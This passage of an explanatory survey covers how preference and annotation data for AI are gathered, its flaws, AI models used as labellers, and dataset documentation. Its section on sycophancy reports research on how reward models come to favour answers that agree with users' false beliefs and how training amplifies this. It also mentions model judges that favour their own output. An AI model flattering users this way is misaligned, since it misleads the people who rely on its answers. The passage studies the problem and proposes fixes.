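PRISM is still far from representative of the world's population. Its participants all speak English and do paid online studies, and they are disproportionately White, Western and educated. Kirk and colleagues also question whether every preference should count. For example, some participants wanted chatbots to seem more human, despite evidence that this can do harm.

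A later dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), records how harmful people think it would be to answer various requests, along with the raters' traits. Predictions tailored to each rater were more accurate than a single consensus prediction. But all the raters were in the United States, all the requests were in English, and nobody rated a chatbot's answers.

### Whether a choice shows a preference

Recruiting more people helps only if their answers reflect views they hold. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should check this before deciding how to combine the answers. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart, which suggests that they had no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues sort labellers' responses into four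 kinds, using examples from PRISM, where some people had scored the same answer more than once.

| Kind of response | What happens | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The labeller has no view but has to answer | One greeting got 10, 50 and 100 | Leave out, or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The labeller forms a view on the spot, from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Improve the question, and interpret with caution |
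| Measurement artifact | The task goes wrong, or the labeller doesn't read carefully | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the labellers |
| Genuine preference | The score reflects real values or tastes, even if they aren't fully settled | A chatbot's agreement with a political opinion got 63 and 85 | Train on it |

The researchers found 44 cases in which the same person had given identical answers scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference. Non-attitudes therefore made up 57 per cent of these contradictory cases, not of all preference data. The classification depends on the researchers' view of which answers a person could reasonably care about.

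Their estimate of how common contradictions are in PRISM is less reliable. They report 136 contradictions among 683 similar pairs, or 20 per cent, but an appendix gives about 55 per cent at the same similarity threshold. The chatbot's replies were identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs. In the others, the second reply may have deserved a different score.

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues examined seven pairs of similar requests, which 100 people had rated for harm from 0 to 100. One researcher judged that three of the pairs asked for the same thing in different words. In those pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7 per cent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, one request seemed clearly worse, but 8 per cent of the time people rated it more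 than 15 points below the other. Seven pairs are too few to show how often this happens with other topics.

Removing inconsistent labellers changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests. The researchers measured consistency by grouping requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and comparing how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of requests. People with less variation within themes counted as more consistent, and on average they rated requests 13 points more harmful. The researchers then repeatedly drew panels of five and compared the majority verdicts with and without the less consistent half of labellers.

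The appendix doesn't show how the researchers arrived at 18.6 per cent. It lists 17 requests that changed verdict when only the more consistent people voted, and 11 that changed when only the less consistent people did. If the researchers added these counts together, removing inconsistent labellers changed the verdict on only about 11 per cent of requests.

The measure can also count careful judgment as inconsistency. Someone who rates a question about deleting their own photos 5 and a request to track an ex-partner 95 varies widely within the theme of privacy, while someone who rates both 80 doesn't vary at all. The filter may therefore have removed some people who were better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, which could also explain why the people it removed gave lower ratings on average. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering would improve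 a reward model.

Defenders of current practice can reply that labellers compare answers instead of scoring them, and that someone whose scores drift may still choose the same answer each time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes easier, and that many judgments of quality are probably stable. Defenders can also reply that the Bradley–Terry formula can include a value for each labeller's reliability. That would give less weight to the choices of someone who always guesses. It would work less well for someone who guesses about greetings but has firm views on abortion.

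A developer can settle part of this dispute cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating at least 5 per cent of items, with 20 or more others in between, which would add about $250 to a $5,000 job. The repeats would expose people who answer at random. They wouldn't reveal that one labeller takes "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, because both may answer consistently.

### Labellers who are tired or distressed

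The same person may also choose differently after hours of work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that labellers under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and postpone practical advice. They call such a change a rater state shift, and work out how it could affect a chatbot trained on those labellers' choices.

Suppose a fifth of the labels come from people under strain, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. That answer's overall share of choices rises by 3 points, for example from 50 to 53 per cent, and its reward lead over the other answer rises from 0 to 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove this shift. If people who work for the same contractor also tend to shift together, a large workforce provides less independent evidence than it seems to. With a correlation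 of 0.1 within teams of 200, a thousand labellers provide about as much evidence as 48 independent ones.

All these numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure any labellers, and they note that the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from people who moderate content or label harmful material. They plan a pilot that would look for comforting language in three versions of an open model, each from a different stage of training. They say it would test the measuring method but could not show that labellers' state caused the language.

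*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured how labelling changed over the course of a job, though the three people it studied were labelling the sentiment of texts rather than choosing between answers. At first, they gave the same label about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row on average. By the sixth and seventh batches, this had risen to between 1.7 and 1.9. The rise was clear for two of the three, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where those two also produced more runs of five or more identical labels.

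This looks like labellers not paying attention, but a different mix of texts could also produce longer runs of the same label. Three equally common labels in random order give runs of 1.5 on average. If one label became three times as common as each of the others, the average would rise to about 1.8, even if the labellers stayed attentive. A company could distinguish between the two explanations by randomly assigning some labellers to see the same comparisons early in the job and others to see them late.

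### Longer answers and more lists

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, traced several stylistic habits from preference data to reward models. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, lists or jargon, and compared the reward models' choices with those of three people. All four reward models had learned from the same public collection of comparisons, so the researchers could look for the habits in that collection too.

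They checked 2,500 of those comparisons. When only one of the two answers contained a list, labellers had chosen that answer 65.5 per cent of the time. The reward models also favoured lists, and their choices conflicted with people's in only about 15 per cent of the tests, so in this case the models had mostly learned what people prefer.

The models favoured jargon more than people did. When only one answer contained jargon, labellers had chosen it just 54.4 per cent of the time. When the researchers added jargon to an answer, the models' choices conflicted with people's more than half the time. Jargon may often appear in expert answers, which people choose for other reasons, and a reward model can't easily separate the jargon from those reasons.

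Bharadwaj and colleagues cite a finding by Singhal and colleagues that longer answers were more likely to win in preference datasets. Longer answers also got higher scores in PRISM, even though the researchers had told the models to stay within 50 words. A longer answer may contain more useful information, but models in the rewriting experiment chose the wordier version 60 per cent of the time.

Collecting more comparisons in the usual way would repeat these patterns. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added pairs in which the exaggerated answer was marked as worse, and trained the reward models further. Conflicts with human choices fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent on average, while the models' scores on a general test stayed about the same.

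### How flattery gets into the reward

Some chatbots agree with users who are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite a study by Sharma and colleagues that found a likely source of sycophancy in the preference data. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis accounted for truthfulness and other qualities.

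Shapira and colleagues then worked out when training makes the habit worse. If the starting model agrees with a user's false statement 20 per cent of the time, agreeing answers have a reward lead of 0.405, and β is 5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.6 and raises the rate to 65 per cent. A model that started at 1 per cent would rise only to 7 per cent. A model that rarely agrees with false statements before training therefore has some protection, even when the reward favours flattery.

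To see how often the reward favours flattery, the researchers took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made flattery more common, and the effect grew with the number of replies. On the rest, the same procedure made flattery less common, so preference training can make a chatbot more truthful as well as more flattering.

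Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that flattery is worse when the person who asks a question also judges the answer, because that person may believe any mistake the question contains. PRISM's participants score answers to their own questions, so although they are more varied, their scores may be more biased towards flattery than those of a team that judges other people's questions.

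As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the chatbot agrees with a false belief. This requires a program that can recognise such agreement. Somebody also has to decide which beliefs are false, which is feasible for trivia questions but much harder for political ones.

### Political slant

The evidence linking preference data to political slant is weaker. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested open-source reward models on pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. The models gave the left-leaning statements higher rewards on average, and the gap was wider for larger models. But the models also differed in their training data and methods, so the comparison can't show whether size, the labellers' politics or something else caused the slant.

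*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues instead that the usual goals of making a model helpful, honest and harmless already correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. If that is right, recruiting equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing labellers would not remove the left-leaning slant as long as both groups followed the same instructions. A developer could test this by giving both groups the same comparisons and instructions, training a separate reward model on each group's choices, and measuring each model's slant.

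### More than one reward

If labellers disagree because they want different things, a developer can train several reward models instead of averaging their preferences in one. Suppose the 60 labellers who preferred A want blunt criticism of their writing, and the other 40 want encouragement first. Using a single reward model tends to result in blunt criticism for everyone, but by training one for each group, the developer can give both groups the feedback they prefer.

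In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues suggested building models for different groups, but noted that someone has to decide which groups get a model, and that a model one group endorses can still affect everyone else. Group membership also predicts individual judgments poorly, as Orlikowski and colleagues found for toxicity labels.

Training a reward model for each person avoids the need to choose groups, and the result from PluriHarms suggests that predictions tailored to each person can be more accurate. But this approach needs many labels and personal details from every user. Ghafouri and colleagues add that personalisation assumes people have stable preferences. A model fitted to someone who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 would mostly learn noise.

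Other researchers have proposed reward models that give each answer a range of rewards instead of a single number. An answer that divides labellers gets a wide range, while one that everybody finds mediocre gets a narrow one. The developer could use this to have the chatbot present both sides of a disputed question, although labellers who guess would also widen the range.

Personal reward models would give users who prefer encouragement to blunt criticism a chatbot that suits them better. But they carry a further risk. If Shapira and colleagues are right about people who judge answers to their own questions, users who believe something false would tend to reward answers that agree with them, and no other labellers' choices would outweigh theirs.

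## Using AI models as labellers

A language model can do much of the work that the earlier sections gave to people. It takes the instructions and an item as its input and produces a class, a score or a choice between two answers. Developers and researchers use such models in three ways:

- **The model labels alone.** Someone writes the rules into a prompt and runs the model over every item, or over a sample whose labels then train a smaller model to do the rest, as the makers of FineWeb-Edu did.
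- **The model proposes and a person confirms.** The labeller sees a suggested label and accepts or changes it.
- **The model judges other models' answers.** Researchers do this to compare chatbots, and developers do it to train them. The judge receives a request, two answers and a written principle, such as "prefer the more honest answer", and its choices serve as preference data.

The best counts cover research papers, because companies seldom publish how they produce their labels. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation. Fewer than 1 per cent of those published before 2023 used model judges. In 2025, 46 per cent did, and 43 per cent used human evaluation. Only 16 per cent of the 2025 papers reported checking the judge against people. The count came from AI labellers, which agreed with human readers 95 per cent of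 the time on whether a paper used a model judge.

There is better evidence that researchers recommend using models to label alone than that they do so. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on labelling for social science and found that 85 recommended using models, at least under some conditions. There is no comparable count for models whose labels are checked by people, although Munir and colleagues describe a broad shift from writing labels to checking them.

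### What models do better

The clearest advantage is cost. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) paid about £0.41 to have three crowdworkers label one sentence from a restaurant review. They estimate that running a model on their own computers costs at most a quarter of a US cent per sentence, though one of the most expensive commercial models would cost about 36 cents. Expert labels cost far more. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) spent about €6,300 of staff time labelling 41 research papers by hand, then had a model process 1,603 more.

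Having a model draft the labels and people check them can also save time. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), this took about 65 per cent less time than labelling by hand.

A model doesn't get bored or skip the instructions, as people sometimes do. Two of the students in the restaurant study misread the guidelines and marked every subject that a sentence did not mention as "neutral". A model can also sort the kind of violent or sexual material that has left some human labellers with insomnia and trauma. Far fewer people then need to see it, though somebody still has to read a sample to check the model.

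### Models against crowds and experts

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. The researchers took 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies and asked one yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether it discusses taxes. The three researchers, all doctoral students, and 13 models labelled the texts separately. In addition, 165 crowdworkers each labelled 20 texts from one study.

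On the seven studies where the researchers agreed with each other most, their average agreement was 0.61 after correcting for chance. All but the oldest model agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven studies, the researchers' agreement with each other was 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. In both groups, crowdworkers agreed with the researchers less than the models did.

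People and models also struggled with the same texts. In the first seven studies, models matched a researcher's label 89 per cent of the time when the other two researchers agreed, and 66 per cent when they didn't. Rewriting the vague instructions for one study raised agreement among the researchers from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models did about as well. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

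This is good evidence that a recent model can replace a careful but untrained reader. It is weaker evidence that one can replace a trained expert, because the researchers deliberately skipped the practice and discussion that a professional team would have had. They also wrote the instructions with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, so the wording may suit models. However, the main findings held for three studies that had their own detailed instructions.

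Donhauser and colleagues tested how useful the labels are for training. Crowdworkers, students and the model Gemma 3 labelled 1,000 German sentences, and an expert revised the existing labels for the same sentences. In the easier task, the labellers chose a subject, such as food or service, and the sentiment towards it. In the harder one, they also marked the exact words. The researchers then trained copies of another model, Llama 3.1, on each set of labels and tested them on 924 sentences labelled by two experts. The scores are F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds; 100 is perfect.

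| Who labelled | Agreement, easier task | Agreement, harder task | Trained model, easier task | Trained model, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 79 | 32 | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 63 | 51 | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 97 | 90 | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | – | – | 86.4 | 71.5 |

Gemma's agreement is between five runs of the same model, so it measures repeatability. This consistency did not make its labels better for training. The source of the labels hardly mattered on the easier task, but the expert's labels were clearly best on the harder one. This may be partly because the expert followed the same updated guidelines as the people who labelled the test data.

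How well models label data varies with the task, so a developer can't assume that a model that does well at one task will do well at another. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a model labelled evaluative language more accurately than trainee linguists did, and almost as accurately as a senior researcher. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites a study in which people marking errors in translations agreed with one another more than models agreed with them.

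### Accepting a plausible suggestion

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring, so having a person confirm each label may not be a reliable safeguard. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect with 410 online workers. The main task used 200 quotes from conversations about COVID-19 in New York. Five people labelled each quote with any of 20 themes, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

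Without suggestions, the workers' labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40 per cent. When workers saw GPT-4's labels first, the overlap rose to between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on how the screen presented them. Workers still accepted the suggestions when told that they came from an AI. The suggestions did not save time either. Workers took 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although the workers who saw suggestions also had to rate them.

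The suggestions changed what a researcher would have concluded about New Yorkers. People applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes when they worked alone and to 19 when they saw GPT-4's labels as text. The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better, with an F1 score of 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced.

Some of the accepted suggestions may have been improvements, since the themes were ambiguous and unaided workers often disagreed. The experiment has no independent standard to settle this. Experts might also resist suggestions better than crowdworkers. But labels that people wrote after seeing a model's answer aren't a fair test of that model. A team that wants both speed and a fair test can show suggestions on most items and hide them on a random subset.

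### Ten votes that count as two

Taking a vote among several models works well only if they make different mistakes, as with people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

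A standard formula converts *k* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones, where *r* is the average correlation:

independent votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For ten models with this correlation, the result is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.391), or about 2.2. A hundred models would give 2.5, and adding more could never raise the result above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine-model panel was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. On a second collection, the panel scored 77.7 per cent and the best model 84.2 per cent. Weighting the models' votes, with the Dawid–Skene algorithm or other methods, recovered little of the loss. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree about, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. That explanation works less well for exam questions with a correct answer. In *Do Large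 Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, and a vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model alone.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Models used as judges can also favour their own output, and *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives this as one reason some researchers avoid them.

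Disagreement between models is still useful. Nakamura and colleagues found about three times as much disagreement on texts that divided people, so it is a cheap way to find items that need a human reader. Agreement is weaker evidence. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, it was right 91 per cent of the time. Nine independent voters, each as accurate as the models, would almost never have been wrong together.

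### Choosing a model until the result fits

Small errors in labels can change the conclusion of a study that uses them. Baumann and colleagues call this "LLM (large language model) hacking". They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several wordings of each prompt. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared each conclusion with the one drawn from human labels.

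About 31 per cent of the conclusions were wrong with the most capable models tested, and about half were wrong with small models. The most common mistake was missing a real difference. Error rates were highest, approaching 70 per cent, for results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The wording of the prompt explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in risk, so careful wording does little to prevent wrong conclusions.

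By choosing among the models and prompts, someone who wanted a particular result could produce a significant difference for 94 per cent of the hypotheses where none existed. Where there was a real difference, they could reverse its direction in 68 per cent of cases. Readers of the published analysis could not tell that the author had tried other settings.

Models have improved since 2025, so the accidental error rate is probably lower now. Some of the "wrong" conclusions may also reflect faults in the human labels, as Nakamura and colleagues would point out. But researchers can still deliberately select the result they want whenever different settings give different answers.

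### Crowdworkers who use chatbots

People hired as an independent check may be using a chatbot themselves. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey on privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded participants' typing, copying and pasting. They estimate that under 10 per cent of participants on Prolific used a chatbot for at least one written answer, compared with over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk.

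Each figure comes from about 50 Americans, and the researchers had to infer chatbot use from behaviour. The survey also asked for written answers, whereas a worker who only has to click on a class has less reason to use a chatbot. Still, the gap between the platforms is too large to be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste made the answers from Mechanical Turk worse.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers about the same problem. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had noticed chatbot text. Many relied on signs such as a generic style or very fast completion, but these signs can lead them to accuse honest workers. More than a third of the 44 had rejected submissions.

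### Training on what models write

Models can write the examples as well as the labels. Such synthetic data can fill a known gap. For instance, if a forum's training data lacks harmless posts with violent words, its operators could generate a thousand of them with a model. For mathematics and code, a program can discard the model's wrong answers before training.

Models that learn from the output of earlier models can lose variety, a problem researchers call model collapse. Suppose one forum post in 100 contains a rare dialect expression. Even a model that learns this rate exactly has a 37 per cent chance of never using the expression in 100 new posts. If the expression is missing and the next model learns only from those posts, it cannot return. After ten such rounds, the chance that the expression has disappeared is over 80 per cent.

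Developers can prevent this loss by keeping the original posts and adding each new batch to them, which also limits random drift. Suppose the average post length in each batch is typically 2 words off the average in the data used to produce it. If each batch replaces the last, the average is typically 20 words off the original after 100 rounds. If the batches accumulate, the hundredth makes up only 1% of the collection, and the typical error never exceeds 2.6 words.

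Keeping the old data does not correct a consistent slant. If every model writes posts one word shorter than those it learned from, the error still grows slowly. Adding a fixed share *h* of new human text in every round stops the growth, and the error settles at (1 − *h*)/*h* words. That is 1 word if half the text is human, but 9 words if only a tenth is. Mixing in real data works if the real data contain the rare cases, stay in the collection, and make up a large enough share to outweigh the model's slant. Developers who crawl the web can't easily tell how much of their text is human, because many pages now contain unmarked model text.

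### Whose judgments remain

When a model replaces human labellers, the labels still depend on the judgment of the people who wrote the principles and of those who produced the model's earlier training data. For instance, a model can apply the forum's ruling on religious mockery to every post without anyone else's input. Where the principle is vague, the model's interpretation depends on its pre-training text and on earlier preference data, such as the choices of OpenAI's 40 contractors.

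An advantage of written principles over a crowd's unspoken standards is that outsiders can read them and object. But a principle such as "avoid harm" doesn't settle most of the difficult cases. A team of people would disagree about those cases, and moderators could tell from the disagreement that their rule was unclear. A single model may interpret the rule the same way every time, so the labels will look settled even where the rule is unclear.

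### Correcting the model with a human sample

Researchers can use a random sample of human labels to estimate how far off a model's total is and correct it. Suppose a model labels all 100,000 posts on a forum and marks 15 per cent as hateful. People then label 400 of the posts, drawn at random. They mark 44 as hateful, while the model marked 62 of the same 400, so the model's share in the sample is too high by 18 in 400, or 4.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from 15 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 10.5 per cent for the whole forum.

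The margin of error depends on how often the model and the people disagree. If they disagree on 26 of the 400 posts, the margin is about 2.5 points either way. The 400 human labels alone would give an estimate of 11 per cent, with a margin of about 3.1 points. Adding the model's labels therefore narrows the margin about as much as adding 220 human labels would, and a more accurate model would narrow it further.

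A team can carry out the whole check like this:

1. Fix the rules, the model and the prompt before looking at any results, and record them.
2. Draw the sample at random from the whole dataset. To compare groups, draw a separate sample from each, because the model may make more mistakes with one of them.
3. Have at least two people label each post without seeing the model's answer, under conditions that rule out chatbots.
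4. Compare the model's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another.
5. Correct the estimate for each group, and report the margin of error.
6. Repeat the analysis with other models and prompts, and publish every result.

Setting a minimum accuracy can't replace step 5. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) sensibly checked a model on 125 papers that people had labelled, and reported only the questions on which it was more than 75 per cent accurate. A model that barely meets that threshold is still wrong nearly a quarter of the time, and if its mistakes are mostly in one direction, the total will be too high or too low.

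Baumann and colleagues found that statistical corrections reduced false discoveries to the expected rate but could increase, by up to 60 percentage points, the share of real differences that were missed. Using 100 human labels and no model kept false discoveries to about 10 per cent.

Some posts may have no single right label, so Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. If 8 per cent of posts are clearly hateful and another 5 per cent could reasonably be labelled either way, the reported share of hateful posts is 8 to 13 per cent. People judge which posts in a random sample are ambiguous, and the team uses that sample to correct an estimate based on how often models disagree.

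The correction moves the total towards the judgments of whoever labelled the sample, but it does not change the individual labels on the other 99,600 posts. If the people who labelled the sample make the same mistake as the model, for instance because none of them knows a dialect used in some of the posts, comparing their labels with the model's will not reveal it.

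## Documenting a dataset and testing a claim of neutrality

Someone who downloads a finished dataset can see the items and the labels, but not the choices that produced them. If the makers didn't write those choices down, later users have to guess, and a wrong guess can lead to a flawed model that still passes every ordinary test.

This happened in the magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) study by Shimron and colleagues, cited by Högberg and colleagues, where performance fell by 47 per cent on new scans. An MRI scanner records radio signals, which software converts into a picture. Researchers train models to produce a good picture from fewer signals, which would shorten the scan. They need the scanner's original signals to do this properly, but some public collections hold only finished pictures, which software may have enlarged or compressed. Running the conversion backwards produces artificial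 signals that are easier to work with than real ones, because the processing has already simplified the picture. Testing on held-back pictures from the same collection could not reveal the problem, because they had gone through the same processing. A note on how the makers had processed the pictures could have warned researchers not to use them for this purpose.

### What a useful record contains

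Manufacturers of electronic components supply a datasheet with each part, giving its test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for datasets. The makers of a dataset answer seven groups of questions, from why they created it to how they will maintain it. They read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. This table applies the most useful entries to a forum's dataset of hateful posts.

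| Entry | What the moderators might write | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To filter posts on this forum | Using the labels to compare countries |
| Sources | Posts that members reported in June | Taking the share of hateful posts as typical |
| Exclusions | Posts not in English, and replies to deleted pictures | Assuming that the filter can handle them |
| Class definitions | Mockery of a religion counts as hateful; jokes within a group don't | Merging the data with a forum that rules the other way |
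| Instructions | The full guidelines, with pictures of the screen | Reading rulings as the labellers' opinions |
| Labellers and pay | Twelve contractors, their languages and training, $9 an hour, 40 posts an hour | Trusting labels on a dialect that nobody spoke |
| Disagreement | Three separate labels for each post | Treating a split vote as certain |
| Unfit uses | Deciding whether to report a member to the police | Using a rough filter for a grave decision |

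People can easily lose track of why a dataset was made. Högberg and colleagues point out that the makers of the popular UCI Adult dataset collected it to demonstrate a program for displaying data, but other people have used it for far more. Gebru and colleagues also ask whether the makers kept the original data. The makers of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, shrank the pictures from 128 pixels a side to 28 because computers in the 1990s were too weak for larger ones. Thousands of models trained on MNIST therefore can't read a digit at its original size, but anyone who still has the larger pictures can undo that choice.

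A datasheet doesn't prove that its answers are true or that the labels measure the right concept, as Gebru and colleagues acknowledge. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2022), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, add that a datasheet may list racial classes without explaining who chose them or how labellers matched a person to a class, so readers may take the classes for granted. One of their examples is Facebook's "real name" rule, under which an algorithm rejected the names of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans. A record of the names in the training data would point to a shortage of Indigenous ones, but it wouldn't show who had decided what a real name is or why Facebook needed such a rule. The objection is sound, and dataset makers can partly address it by recording in the datasheet who asked for each class and which alternatives they rejected.

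### How often makers fill in the record

The documentation of popular datasets often lacks the most important entries. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four websites.

| Information on the download page | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks for which people have used the dataset | 95% |
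| What each item is | 92% |
| How the makers sampled, cleaned or labelled the data | 39% |
| Who collected the data, and their pay | 8% |
| Uses for which the dataset is unsuitable | 2% |

The forms that websites provide affect what dataset makers write. On Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models and datasets, the form has tags for the people who processed or labelled the data, and 44 per cent of datasets gave some information about them. On the other three sites, no datasets did. Popular datasets also tend to have fuller documentation. Yang (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 7,433 documented datasets on Hugging Face and found that every suggested section was filled in for 86 per cent of the 100 most downloaded, compared with 7.9 per cent of those that nobody had downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, or makers may write more once they have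 users.

Research papers contain more information about datasets than download pages do. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) looked for 30 kinds of information in 602 papers that introduce datasets, and found 19 on average. More than 90 per cent of the papers discussed limitations, but fewer than a quarter gave the dates of collection. These figures are approximate, because an AI model extracted the information and people checked its work on only 102 of the papers. Even so, the contrast with download pages suggests that people who take the data without reading the paper miss many of the warnings.

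Even research papers often give incomplete information about labellers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from papers on language processing published between 2018 and 2025. For 90 per cent of the tasks, the papers said how the researchers had recruited labellers, but they mentioned training for only 19 per cent and made the guidelines available for 34 per cent. Some researchers may have trained their labellers without reporting it. The papers also gave less detail about tasks in which people judged a model's output than about tasks in which people built a dataset, although such judgments often support a paper's main claim.

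Asking authors to improve their reporting has had no obvious effect. In 2022 the main conferences in the field introduced a checklist that covers data and labelling. Reporting had been improving since 2018, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that it improved more slowly after the checklist, with no clear jump. A stricter approach is to refuse papers that lack a record of their data. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS required all dataset submissions in 2026 to include a file in a standard format called Croissant, with answers about collection, labelling and risks. *Croissant Baker* (2026) counted 426 papers with a retrievable Croissant file among the 497 in the conference's 2025 dataset track, though such a file can still contain little information. Of the 71 papers without one, 69 had given no public address for the data.

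Programs can fill in some datasheet entries, such as the number of items and the file format. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted the questions to make people think. A program can copy a stated limitation from a paper, but it can't make the authors look for one they have missed. Dataset creators could reasonably automate the counts and leave purpose, exclusions and unsuitable uses to the people who made those decisions.

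### Whether a datasheet changes anyone's decision

The best direct evidence comes from a small experiment in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020). Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud while they planned a face-recognition system to spot repeat thieves and "suspicious behaviour" in a chain of jewellery shops. Boyd deliberately chose sample photographs of which 71 per cent showed men and 89 per cent showed people who appeared to be White. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet that described the imbalance and the possibility that the people shown had not consented.

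Seven of those 11 raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with 4 of the 12 who had no datasheet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Only four of the seven were reading the datasheet when they first raised a problem. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were already on people's minds. Too few engineers made decisions during the task for Boyd to compare the two groups' decisions.

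One engineer's reaction suggests how a datasheet can help people notice problems. The engineer dismissed most of the questions as irrelevant until reaching one about whether anyone had analysed the dataset's effect on the people in it. The answer was no, and the engineer said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." But asking directly may work just as well. Boyd asked about ethical and legal problems in the interviews, and by the end everyone without a datasheet had named at least one.

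Filling in a datasheet doesn't always make people think in this way. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) asked 14 employees of a large technology company to answer a datasheet's questions about a dataset they had recently used. The employees thought documentation was useful, but they did not connect the questions with possible harm. They were more concerned with whether they had permission to use a dataset than with whether they should. The researchers had removed the advice on when to answer each question, so the study was not a fair test of datasheets as Gebru and colleagues designed them.

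*What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports an experiment in which adding detailed descriptions to models led to a moderate rise in downloads. This shows that documenting models can attract users, but not that it deters anyone from using an unsuitable model.

Miceli and colleagues note that companies commissioning data work often regard its details as trade secrets and documentation as an optional expense. Labellers who fear losing their accounts are unlikely to volunteer what went wrong.

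### What the law requires

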